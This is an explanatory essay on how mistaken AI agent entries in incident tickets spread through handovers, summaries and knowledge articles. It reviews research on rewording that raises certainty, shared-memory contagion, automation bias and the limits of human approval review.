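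The agent's comment is the easiest of these entries to check, because an engineer who knows that the alarm came from Europe can see from the comment alone that the agent used the wrong graph. The handover note does not include enough detail for anyone to spot the mistake.

Under the shop's rules, a fault that doesn't affect payments is medium priority, so the system pages nobody on the payments team. The database team finds the backup and starts rescheduling it to run at night. Meanwhile, the outgoing engineer writes the handover note with a summarising tool. The reading is almost four hours old by then, but the note reports it in the present tense. Support staff base the customer notice on the manager's summary, and customers whose cards have failed try again because the company has told them payments are working.

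The connection to the bank recovers by itself at 20:40, shortly after the database team finishes moving the backup. The move seems to have fixed the problem, so the team records a database fault as the cause. A week later, a program drafts a knowledge article, a page of advice for similar faults, from the resolved ticket. The next agent to investigate slow European checkouts will probably find the article.

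The agent made only the first comment and the two field changes. People wrote or approved most of the later copies, and they could have spread a colleague's mistake in the same way.

### Rewriting removes doubt

The word "probably" disappeared at the handover. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models change how certain a statement sounds. They asked five models to paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, then had another model judge which version of each sentence expressed more certainty. The level of certainty changed in 24% to 38% of the paraphrases, depending on the model. In one case, the paraphrase stated that lung disease explained what the X-ray showed, when the report had called it only a possible explanation.

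Across the radiology tasks, which also included rewriting sentences for patients, four of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it. The fifth, Llama 3.3, lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

Changes in certainty can build up over successive rewrites. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased its own output, the share of radiology sentences that were more certain than the original rose from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five. A larger model may not help much, since Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty in 17% of sentences after one rewrite. In a test on scientific findings, telling models to preserve the original certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases, but around 40% of the rewrites still changed the level of certainty.

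The rates were lower for longer texts. When models rewrote whole radiology reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences, and in summaries of academic abstracts it changed in 15% to 25% of the claims. A shift handover is a summary, but its content is closer to a radiology report because both describe what somebody observed in a particular case, so it is hard to say which rate would apply to tickets. Belem and colleagues also haven't checked their method for longer texts against human judgements.

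People also drop doubts. When the researchers applied the same measure to human-written news versions of scientific findings, certainty had changed in 24% of them, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' versions. The comparison is rough, because journalists may have known more about the research than the original sentence contained.

Informally worded doubts may be the most likely to disappear when a ticket is summarized. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, shortening the transcripts mainly removed conversational hedges, though the effect depended on how the researchers prepared the input. If summarizing tickets has a similar effect, a summary would be more likely to drop the doubt from an engineer's "not sure, but it looks like the database" than from "cause unconfirmed".

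### Copies without a source, a time or an author

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "provenance collapse" for stored information that nobody can trace to its origin. Provenance is the record of who or what wrote an entry, when, and from which data. The handover note in the shop shows who wrote the note and when, but not where the latency reading came from or when it was taken. A reader at 18:05 would see that the note is five minutes old, but not how old the reading is.

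Software can preserve provenance if every copy passes through it. Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a shared memory service for agents, with 50 chains of entries, each four steps deep, and identified the correct writer at every step. Three of the five researchers work for Caura.ai, and they tested one live service without comparing it with others. Such software also can't trace a conclusion that a manager reads in a ticket and types into an email, because that copy doesn't pass through it.

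Even detailed tracking can point to the wrong person. Epic, a widely used patient record system, records where each character in a note came from, but Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* that it may credit someone who passed the text on rather than its original author. In the shop, similar tracking might trace the customer notice back only as far as the manager, several steps short of the graph.

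### Counts and automatic rules

A monthly dashboard might show that the shop had 41 database incidents. One of them was a payment fault, but nobody could tell that from the total. Occasional random mistakes may do little harm to the count, because some real database faults will end up in other categories and partly offset them. But if the agent tends to open the North American graph whenever the alarm doesn't name a region, its mistakes will all push the count in the same direction. The shop may then spend money on its database while the connection to the bank remains unreliable.

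Automatic rules also use only the value in a field. Before anyone could have read the word "probably", the shop's ticketing system had assigned the ticket to a team without paging the payments engineers. The results can then look like further evidence. An evening engineer who sees the database team working on a medium-priority ticket may assume that somebody has confirmed the cause and the priority, when both came from the same misread graph.

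### Copied errors in patient records

A similar problem occurs in hospitals, where doctors often write a patient's daily note by copying parts of earlier ones. In the intensive care unit that Grattan and colleagues studied, the share of copied text in junior doctors' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 notes against test results, medication records and signed orders, and found 521 errors, about three per note. At least one error appeared in 86% of the notes. In 46% of the notes, some of the copied text came from another author.

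One note contained "No new imaging", copied from a note written two days earlier, although the patient had had two scans in the previous 24 hours. Another recorded that a patient's oxygen measurement had improved and that the doctors were stopping a heart drug, but by the time the note was final, the measurement had fallen and they had restarted the drug. In the same way, "payments unaffected" can mislead the evening shift even when the original reading was correct.

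However, 61% of the errors behind the 86% figure were omissions, such as a plan that didn't mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 28% contradicted the records, and 11% were statements that had become outdated. So about two in five errors were false statements of the kind that spread in the shop.

The study also doesn't show that copied text contains more errors than typed text, because the reviewer looked only at copied text. Outdated statements were more common in notes with a larger share of copied text, but the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The other types of error showed no such correlation. The researchers didn't follow individual errors from note to note or assess whether they harmed patients.

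Clinicians' accounts help explain how such errors persist. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, all the respondents thought copying could increase errors, and some admitted forgetting to update copied text, especially when they were busy. A doctor quoted in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives* complained that senior doctors come to rely on junior colleagues to document the ward round, although the juniors' notes miss subtle details. That reliance resembles the manager's use of the handover note.

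The hospital evidence applies best to the parts of a ticket that people rewrite or carry forward, such as handover notes and descriptions. Comment threads are safer in one respect, because new comments usually leave the old ones in place with their authors and dates. But doctors see an intensive care patient every day, so they have regular chances to notice an error, while engineers may never check a system for a fault again once it is over.

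### Agents that take an entry as fact

D'Antonio and Xie, who ran an agent on the AWS team's tickets, recommend that agents not have direct access to their own feedback. They warn that an agent that reads its own wrong answer will convince itself to suggest bad solutions. They present this as a lesson from their project and did not measure the effect. They also recommend letting agents review past tickets, which conflicts with the first recommendation if those tickets contain the agent's comments. To follow both, the software would first have to remove those comments and any sentences that people had copied from them.

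*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect in shared memory, a store of text that several agents can search and add to. Teams of six agents wrote claims about fictional events into the store, and another agent then answered questions using only the store. The researchers ran the test with Claude Opus 5 and three small open models.

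When the store contained one false claim and no competing true claim, the answering agent repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. The agent had no other source, so its only alternative was to decline to answer, as it did whenever the store was empty.

The agent did considerably better when there was also a competing true claim, giving only the false answer in 15% of trials and both answers in another 29%. But when there were at least three false claims and a single true one, it gave only the false answer in 42% of trials. The evidence that a true claim helps comes from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth.

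Copies of a claim can also look like independent support. Li and colleagues tested rules that accepted a claim only if at least two separate sources backed it. The rules blocked exact copies, but reworded copies usually passed as separate sources. With reworded copies, the answering agent adopted the false claim in 65% to 72% of trials. A language model normally rewords a ticket entry when summarising it. In the shop, an agent could therefore count the handover note, the manager's summary and the knowledge article as three sources for a conclusion that came from one graph.

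A rule that accepted only authoritative types of source did better across the whole test, with false answers in 6% to 9% of trials. But in trials where a false copy carried the label of an official register, the rate rose to 70%. The recorded cause of a resolved ticket might carry similar authority, whether a person or software filled it in.

Repetition mostly added agreement to existing errors rather than creating new ones. When the researchers stopped the Claude agents from reading the shared memory, the agents proposed fewer claims, down from 8.3 to 2.2 per run. But the number of false claims that entered the memory barely changed, from 28 to 27 across 60 runs, because most of them had come from the material the agents received at the start. For tickets, this suggests that preventing agents from reading earlier entries would reduce misleading agreement but wouldn't prevent the original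 misreading.

An agent working on a live fault is better placed than the answering agent in this study, because it can also query the system. The study more closely matches an agent that searches old tickets after the logs have gone. But Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs suggests that access to evidence may not be enough. In 74 of those runs, agents kept a wrong belief and reused it. The error commonly passed from one agent's working notes to another agent and then into an action.

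Groups of agents can also come to share a false memory. According to *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), nearly all the agents tested were highly vulnerable to this, particularly on ambiguous or specialised subjects. The causes of incidents are often both ambiguous and specialised.

Other errors spread less reliably. *Memory Contagion* (2026) examined whether a bias in the program that grades agents' work, such as a preference for long answers, passes through stored records to later agents. The preference for length spread in an older DeepSeek model even when only 20% of the records were biased, and the researchers found no safe level. But it didn't spread in two newer models, and a bias towards authority didn't spread in any of 15 experiments.

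*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, summarizes this research in one clause, which mentions the lack of a safe level but neither exception. The survey may have relied on an earlier version of the paper. Still, anyone who read only that clause would think the effect was more general than the experiments showed, so research summaries can lose qualifications much as shift handovers do.

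### The effect of volume and trust

A rough calculation shows why the number of entries and the independence of their readers matter. The figures below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

Suppose agents write 500 entries a week and 2%, or 10, are wrong. Three people read each entry, and each has a 30% chance of catching an error. If they check independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so on average 3.4 of the 10 errors survive. If the second and third readers trust the first instead of checking, on average seven survive.

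| Entries a week | Error rate | Wrong entries | Survive three independent checks | Survive if later readers trust the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 10 | 3.4 | 7 |
| 1,500 | 1% | 15 | 5.1 | 10.5 |

In the second row, a better agent makes half as many mistakes per entry but writes three times as many entries, so the number of wrong entries rises from 10 to 15. The error rate would have to fall to about 0.67% to keep that number at 10. The agent may still be worth using, because the additional entries may be useful or may replace entries in which people would have made mistakes.

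The second row also assumes that readers check as carefully as before, although they have three times as much to read. If each reader's chance of catching an error fell from 30% to 10%, about 11 of the 15 errors would go uncaught even with independent checks. D'Antonio and Xie mention the related risk that engineers may start to ignore an agent's suggested runbook changes if there are too many.

Uncorrected errors also accumulate. In the first row, about 180 wrong entries would remain after a year if readers check independently, and about 360 if they trust what they read. These would be 0.7% and 1.4% of the year's 26,000 entries, so most search results would still be right. The danger is greater if agents keep retrieving the same wrong entry, as they might with a knowledge article about a common fault.

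### When many readers correct an error

A mistake in a shared record can also be easier to correct than a private one, because several people may see it and one of them may know it's wrong. This works when readers have evidence of their own. In the shop, support staff learn about failed cards from callers, independently of the graph. If one of them writes in the ticket that European customers can't pay, the payments team may hear about the fault within minutes. But having more staff read the ticket doesn't help correct it if they only repeat to callers that payments are working.

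Experiments with agents in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) support this distinction. One agent in each group of three read a false passage before answering a question. Some groups discussed the question, while in others the members answered separately and then took a majority vote. Discussion was never significantly better. On moral questions, discussion that also ended in a vote was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate than voting alone, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others instead of being outvoted.

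Discussion did improve accuracy when two or all three agents had read the false passage, by up to 24 points over separate answers, or up to 29 when the group had to reach a consensus. The agents presumably drew on what they already knew about the subject. That knowledge would be less useful for a ticket, because an agent would have to check the right graph to find out whether European payments are working tonight.

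An agent's comment can also make its readers less independent. D'Antonio and Xie report that different engineers tended to settle on similar solutions when they received the same suggestions. They count this tendency as a benefit, which it is when the suggestions are right, but it also makes a second engineer less likely to find what the first one missed when a suggestion is wrong.

A correction must also get into the record and stay visible. MemClaw rejected some corrections because they looked like duplicates of the entries they contradicted. Its near-duplicate filter ran before its contradiction check, so these corrections never reached the check. A ticketing system that merges similar entries could make the same mistake with "payments affected" and "payments unaffected", which differ by only two letters.

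Even a visible correction may not reach the copies. If the payments team writes "wrong region, payments are down" under the agent's comment at 19:30, anyone who opens the ticket can see it, but the manager's summary and the customer notice stay wrong until somebody remembers to change them. Readers are therefore most likely to correct an error in an open ticket, while the fault is still there to examine and people with different evidence are writing in the same place. They are least likely to correct one in the knowledge article, which people read one at a time, months later, with no failed payment to compare it with.

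## Why people act on wrong entries

In the online shop, the outgoing engineer could have seen that the agent was wrong by opening the European payments graph before she wrote the handover note. She may have skipped this check because she trusted the agent too much, because she reasonably decided that an agent with a good record didn't need checking, or because she ran out of time at the end of her shift, and the handover note would look the same in each case.

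Only the first explanation is automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that this bias also involves discounting information that contradicts the automated output. Relying on a machine isn't a mistake in itself, so judging when an engineer has relied on one too much takes some care.

### Acting on bad advice and missing what the agent left out

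Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong output without examining it critically. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. According to Bengio and colleagues, people made both errors with older, non-AI systems in aviation and monitoring.

As an example of a commission error, suppose an agent comments that a report job failed because the disk is full. The engineer opens the disk graph, which shows 8% in use, but she assumes the graph is out of date and enlarges the disk.

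As an example of an omission error, suppose a network switch fails and the agent lists five services that have stopped but misses a sixth, the payroll export. The engineer would normally go through the whole monitoring dashboard. This time she works only from the agent's list, restores the five services and resolves the ticket. The payroll export stays down, so nobody gets paid on Friday.

Omission errors are probably harder to trace afterwards because there is no record of the missed step. The engineer who enlarged the disk left a record of the unnecessary change right below the comment that prompted it, while the only record from the engineer who forgot the payroll export is a list of five successful repairs.

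### Reasonable trust, first figures and lack of time

Suppose an agent's comments are right 95% of the time and each takes ten minutes to check. An engineer who checks 20 comments spends more than three hours and finds one error on average. That is probably a waste of time if the tickets are about a slow internal web page, but worthwhile if the company is about to tell customers that payments are working. Someone who acts on a wrong entry may therefore have made a reasonable decision not to check it. She shows automation bias if she trusts the agent more than its record justifies or ignores contrary evidence she already has.

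Trusting a machine can also improve people's decisions. The Radiological Society of North America describes a 2025 study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support than without it, and there was no evidence that they took longer.

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, whether it comes from a machine, a colleague or a newspaper. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treat anchoring on machine advice as closely related to automation bias. One common way to measure it is the "weight of advice":

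weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an engineer thinks an outage affects 100 customers, reads the agent's estimate of 500 and settles on 300, she has moved halfway to the agent's figure, which is a weight of 0.5 (200 ÷ 400). A weight of 0 means she ignored the agent, and 1 means she adopted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that 0.5 is generally a rational weight for independent, well-meant advice, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. So an engineer who moves halfway may be using the agent's estimate well.

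The formula requires a first estimate, which people handling tickets often don't have. In the AWS team, the agent usually commented within a minute of the ticket arriving, before an engineer could have formed a view. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming a hypothesis.

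Time pressure is harder to separate from automation bias because it can make the bias worse. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. In each round, they assessed half the images under time pressure, which increased their reliance on the AI. Wrong advice didn't overturn correct judgements more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Earlier research is mixed, and some studies found that people relied on automation less when time was short.

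An engineer who accepts a wrong comment because she is handling three other outages might check it on a quieter night. If she accepts it then too, lack of time wasn't the main reason.

### When correcting an error takes effort

In the largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 members of the public in the United States to extract greenhouse gas emissions figures from tables in company reports. Each person reviewed ten suggested figures labelled as AI-generated. The researchers controlled the suggestions, so they knew which ones were wrong.

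Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. These participants corrected less and accepted more wrong suggestions. The researchers assigned this extra step at random, so it probably caused the difference. Offering some participants a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic factor. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier, in a survey that seemed unrelated to the task. Sceptics found errors more reliably, while people who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions. But researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have done better because they are more careful readers.

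Bengio and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of automation bias, but the result about effort has another possible explanation. A participant who suspects that a figure in the emissions table is wrong may let it stand because she doesn't care enough about the table to do extra work, rather than because she trusts the AI too much.

The next person to read a ticket sees the same wrong entry whether a colleague believed it or doubted it and left it alone. Accepting the priority or owner an agent has entered takes no action, while changing it may mean finding the right value, writing a reason and persuading another team to take the ticket. If the experiment is a guide, the more of these steps a ticketing system requires, the more wrong entries staff will leave in place, even when they doubt them.

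Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people reviewing machine suggestions made more systematic errors than people working alone, whose errors were more random. They warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate accuracy when they have all seen the same suggestion.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Professionals can make the same kind of error in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

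Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist rated about two correctly, and a very experienced one rated five or six correctly.

These figures compare mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, so part of the gap comes from the right suggestions helping. Comparing the wrong-advice results with the same radiologists' unaided readings of the same images would show how many correct judgements were lost because of the wrong advice.

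*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The order of the suggestions also matters. Ten correct answers in a row followed by 12 errors in 40 is close to the worst case, because readers learn to trust the system just before it becomes unreliable. Something similar could happen with a ticket agent after a software update or when it starts receiving tickets about an unfamiliar service.

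### Cancers that the AI did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested omission errors. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with AI software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software failed to mark.

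Working alone, the readers had found a median of 71% of these 14 cancers, or about ten. With the AI they found 39%, or five to six. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases (0.44, down from 0.47).

The software's false alarms did not lead readers into more commission errors overall. In 14 cases without cancer, the software marked areas as suspicious. The readers correctly cleared 21% of these cases without AI and 39% with it. In one normal mammogram with three marks, six of the ten readers wrongly picked out an area on their own, but only two did with the AI. The software showed a suspicion score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers.

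AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full paper, describes the work as a pilot study and notes that the researchers advise caution. The sample was small, and the readers always used the AI in the second session, so something else about that session could have contributed to the results. The test also contained far more missed cancers than a normal screening clinic would see.

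Even so, the pattern resembles Liu and Gao's finding that false assurances did more harm than false alarms when language models checked code. An engineer can look for a fault that an agent wrongly reports and find that it isn't there, but she has nothing to check when the agent omits the payroll export.

### Experiments in which people resisted wrong advice

In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, wrong AI advice led pathologists to abandon a correct judgement in about 7% of cases, similar to the 6% to 11% an earlier review found in other medical fields. The 28 pathologists each assessed 20 images with AI help, making 560 estimates in total, so if the 7% is a share of all of them, about 39 went from right to wrong. Overall, the pathologists performed better with the AI than without it.

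The 7% is not directly comparable with the much higher mammography results because the two studies counted different things. Rosbach and colleagues counted only reversals of an expert's initially correct judgement. Their experts had also made those judgements two weeks before seeing the suggestion, while Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw it from the start. Like the radiologists, an engineer reading a ticket usually sees the entry before forming a judgement.

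*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. Kahn and colleagues conclude that distrust of algorithms was more common than automation bias in both groups. Distrust can also be deadly. According to the paper, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by their ship's computer in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

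However, the 44% and 45% are open to doubt because they seem to cover nearly every easy round with advice from an algorithm, including rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The study gave each cadet five easy rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with advice from an algorithm, which gives roughly 519 easy rounds with such advice. The percentages are based on 516. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and changed nothing would then count as having rejected it.

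That would explain why, if about half the advice was correct, the cadets "rejected" roughly nine-tenths of it even though they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. The experiment is better evidence that people often stick with their first answer than that they distrust algorithms.

The trials in which the algorithm gave wrong advice are more informative. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These rates may understate susceptibility, since participants who had already chosen the wrong answer had no reason to switch.

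It isn't clear that military training explains the gap. The public group's practice scores averaged 52%, about what guessing between two options would achieve, and it makes sense for someone who is guessing to take advice. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people were not randomly assigned to West Point.

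### What expertise protects against

Ziadeh and Knoche looked at why nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. Of the nine, five gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant knowledge but gave them unfamiliar work, such as medical students labelling articles by topic.

Three more studies gave experts tasks from their own field and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. (The breakdown covers ten studies, one more than the survey's count.) All four studies that found no such bias also used experts on realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

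On this view, an engineer who must deal with the consequences of a bad repair should be less vulnerable than the emissions annotators. But the mammography results show that the protection is incomplete, because those radiologists were also doing a familiar task. In another experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. The table shows the effect of experience in both studies.

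| Measure | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly with a right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly with a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Scans rated unremarkable without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| The same scans rated unremarkable when the AI falsely reported an aneurysm | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

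Very experienced readers of the brain scans were not swayed by the false findings. Each percentage for the scans comes from only 30 ratings, so it is uncertain, but both studies found the same pattern. Rosbach and colleagues found that experienced pathologists, and those who were confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Higher confidence while using the AI was associated with relying on it more.

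Experience may protect people less against omission errors. The screening readers who overlooked so many unmarked cancers had a median of 14 years' experience. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an older study of computer-aided detection, in which the software raised the share of cancers that the weakest readers found by 1.6 percentage points and lowered the share that the six strongest found by 14.5 points.

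One possible reason is that an expert can recognise a false claim from what she knows, but to notice a missing one she has to keep searching after the system's output suggests there is nothing left to find. The strongest readers would also have found more of the cancers unaided, so there were more that the system could cause them to miss. For tickets, this suggests that a senior engineer will probably reject an obviously wrong diagnosis, but may not notice that the agent's list of affected services is missing one.

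People can also lose expertise they stop using. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. If engineers lose diagnostic skill in the same way, the senior staff who now catch an agent's errors may gradually catch fewer.

### A ticket entry compared with a chatbot's answer

The participants in these experiments were online workers, clinicians, cadets and members of the public, not on-call engineers or security analysts. They were shown suggestions on a screen rather than entries in a shared record, so any claim about how persuasive a ticket entry is compared with a chatbot's answer is largely inference.

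An entry's place in an official record probably makes it more persuasive. People expect to judge a chatbot's reply for themselves, but when a resolved ticket lists "database fault" as the cause, they may assume that the organisation has already judged it. However, staff who have learned that their tickets are often out of date may trust the record less than a fresh answer. Colleagues can also object to an entry in the ticket's comment thread, which they can't do in a private chat.

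The evidence is mixed on whether a colleague's name gives an entry even more weight. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy to the same extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. In the aircraft experiment, too, neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an algorithm than for a human analyst.

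The claim that the source had been tested extensively did influence the cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read this and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Members of the public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Labeling an entry as automated may therefore matter less than giving information about how reliable the agent is. This fits the Meta incident, in which the employee knew that the reply was automated and followed it anyway.

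A name on a ticket may still matter for reasons a one-off experiment can't capture. An engineer knows which colleagues are careful, and she can call the one who wrote the entry. When an agent's conclusion reaches her under the manager's name, as in the shop, she may trust it as much as she trusts the manager.

AI agents that read tickets may respond to names differently than people do. Roy and colleagues gave Claude models a false finding about a medical image after the models had answered correctly. Claude Opus 5 abandoned its correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool, and in 10 of 13 when it arrived as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The format changed along with the attribution, and the sample was very small, so the name may not be the cause. But an agent might give a wrong conclusion more weight once a person has copied it into a handover note.

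Fluent writing could also make a wrong entry more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language from generative models worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. Chatbot answers are fluent too, but in a ticket the agent's neat paragraph may appear next to an engineer's "not sure, still looking", which could make the agent seem better informed than it is.

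Urgency gives people a reason to accept whatever explanation is available. The pathology experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, and an outage, with customers complaining and a manager wanting updates, is probably more stressful than a timed web experiment. But engineers also get quick feedback during an outage, which the pathologists didn't. If the engineer enlarges the disk and the reports still fail, she knows within minutes that the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. Urgency is therefore most dangerous when the action can't easily be undone, or when the wrong entry leads people to do nothing.

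Staff who share a ticket queue with an agent see much of its past performance, which also affects how they respond to its entries. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Beck and colleagues cite research which found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it fail, even if it still outperforms humans. So a good ticket agent's rare mistakes may go unnoticed for months, and then one embarrassing mistake may lead the team to ignore its correct comments too.

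Some readers of a ticket can check an entry much more easily than others. An engineer with the right dashboard open can test "payments unaffected" in a minute. Support staff can't open the graph, so they would have to interrupt an engineer during an outage. A chatbot user usually knows why she asked a question and what she will do with the answer, but a ticket's readers include people who never asked for the information, and many of them have no practical way to check it.

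## What approval, narrower permissions, checks and reversal can prevent

Many of a ticket's readers can't check an agent's entry themselves, so an organisation has to catch errors before those readers see them, limit what a wrong entry can trigger, or repair the results afterwards. Approval steps, narrower permissions, automatic checks, labels and reversal each help with part of this, but each takes staff time or makes the agent less useful.

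### Approval before an entry takes effect

In an approval step, a person accepts, edits or rejects the agent's draft before colleagues can see it or any automatic rule can act on it. The approver usually reads a paragraph and decides whether it seems right, so she mainly catches errors that she can recognise from the text or from what she already knows. She could in principle catch every kind of error by repeating the agent's whole investigation.

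Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in a 2025 simulation published in npj Digital Medicine. They gave 20 primary care physicians AI-written replies to 18 patient messages and asked them to edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the replies contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child for a stomach bug.

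At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, and on average a physician missed two thirds of the errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four per draft made edits but left the error in. A team that treats edits as a sign of careful review could therefore badly overestimate how much its approvers check.

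In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have paid less attention because most of the drafts were fine. More than one in five drafts contained an error, but a good agent might make an error in only one comment in a hundred, so a person approving its comments may pay even less attention.

The simulation was small, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation doesn't show how often they would have made similar mistakes in replies they wrote themselves.

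### Transcriptionists and physicians as reviewers

Human review has had much more encouraging results in speech recognition. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes that physicians dictated in 2016. It counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how somebody interpreted the note.

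Each percentage is the share of notes with at least one such error. Professional transcriptionists edited the software's text, then the physicians reviewed and signed it.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's edit | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
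| After the physician's review | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Errors fell by 91% at the transcriptionists' stage and by 49% at the physicians' stage. The physicians' stage is the closer match for an approval step, and its result is not far from that of Biro and colleagues' physicians, who dealt with about a third of the faulty drafts. O'Kane and colleagues don't mention the transcriptionists when they give the overall figure, so a reader could easily credit the clinicians with the whole improvement. An organisation that used the overall figure to justify having a busy engineer approve an agent's comments would probably expect too much of that check.

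The transcriptionists had several advantages. They could compare the text with the recording, and editing was their job rather than an interruption to it. Many of the errors also looked odd on the page. For example, the software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated", which a reader can spot without knowing anything about the patient. The faulty replies in the simulation, by contrast, were plausible, and two of them left out a warning. The dictating physicians knew what they had meant to say, which may explain why they did somewhat better than the physicians checking a machine's advice. But they could catch only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed, which were presumably the harder ones.

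The studies can't show how much each of these advantages contributed. Access to the recording is the easiest for a service desk to copy. In the online shop, an approver who sees only "payments look unaffected" has little to go on. If the approval screen also shows the alarm and the graph the agent used, she can see that one concerns Europe and the other North America. D'Antonio and Xie recommend giving the human operator access to everything the agent can query, which would let an approver investigate further.

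Reviewers can miss omissions even when there is a recording. One physician dictated a dose of the painkiller oxycodone every four hours "PRN", meaning only as needed. The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

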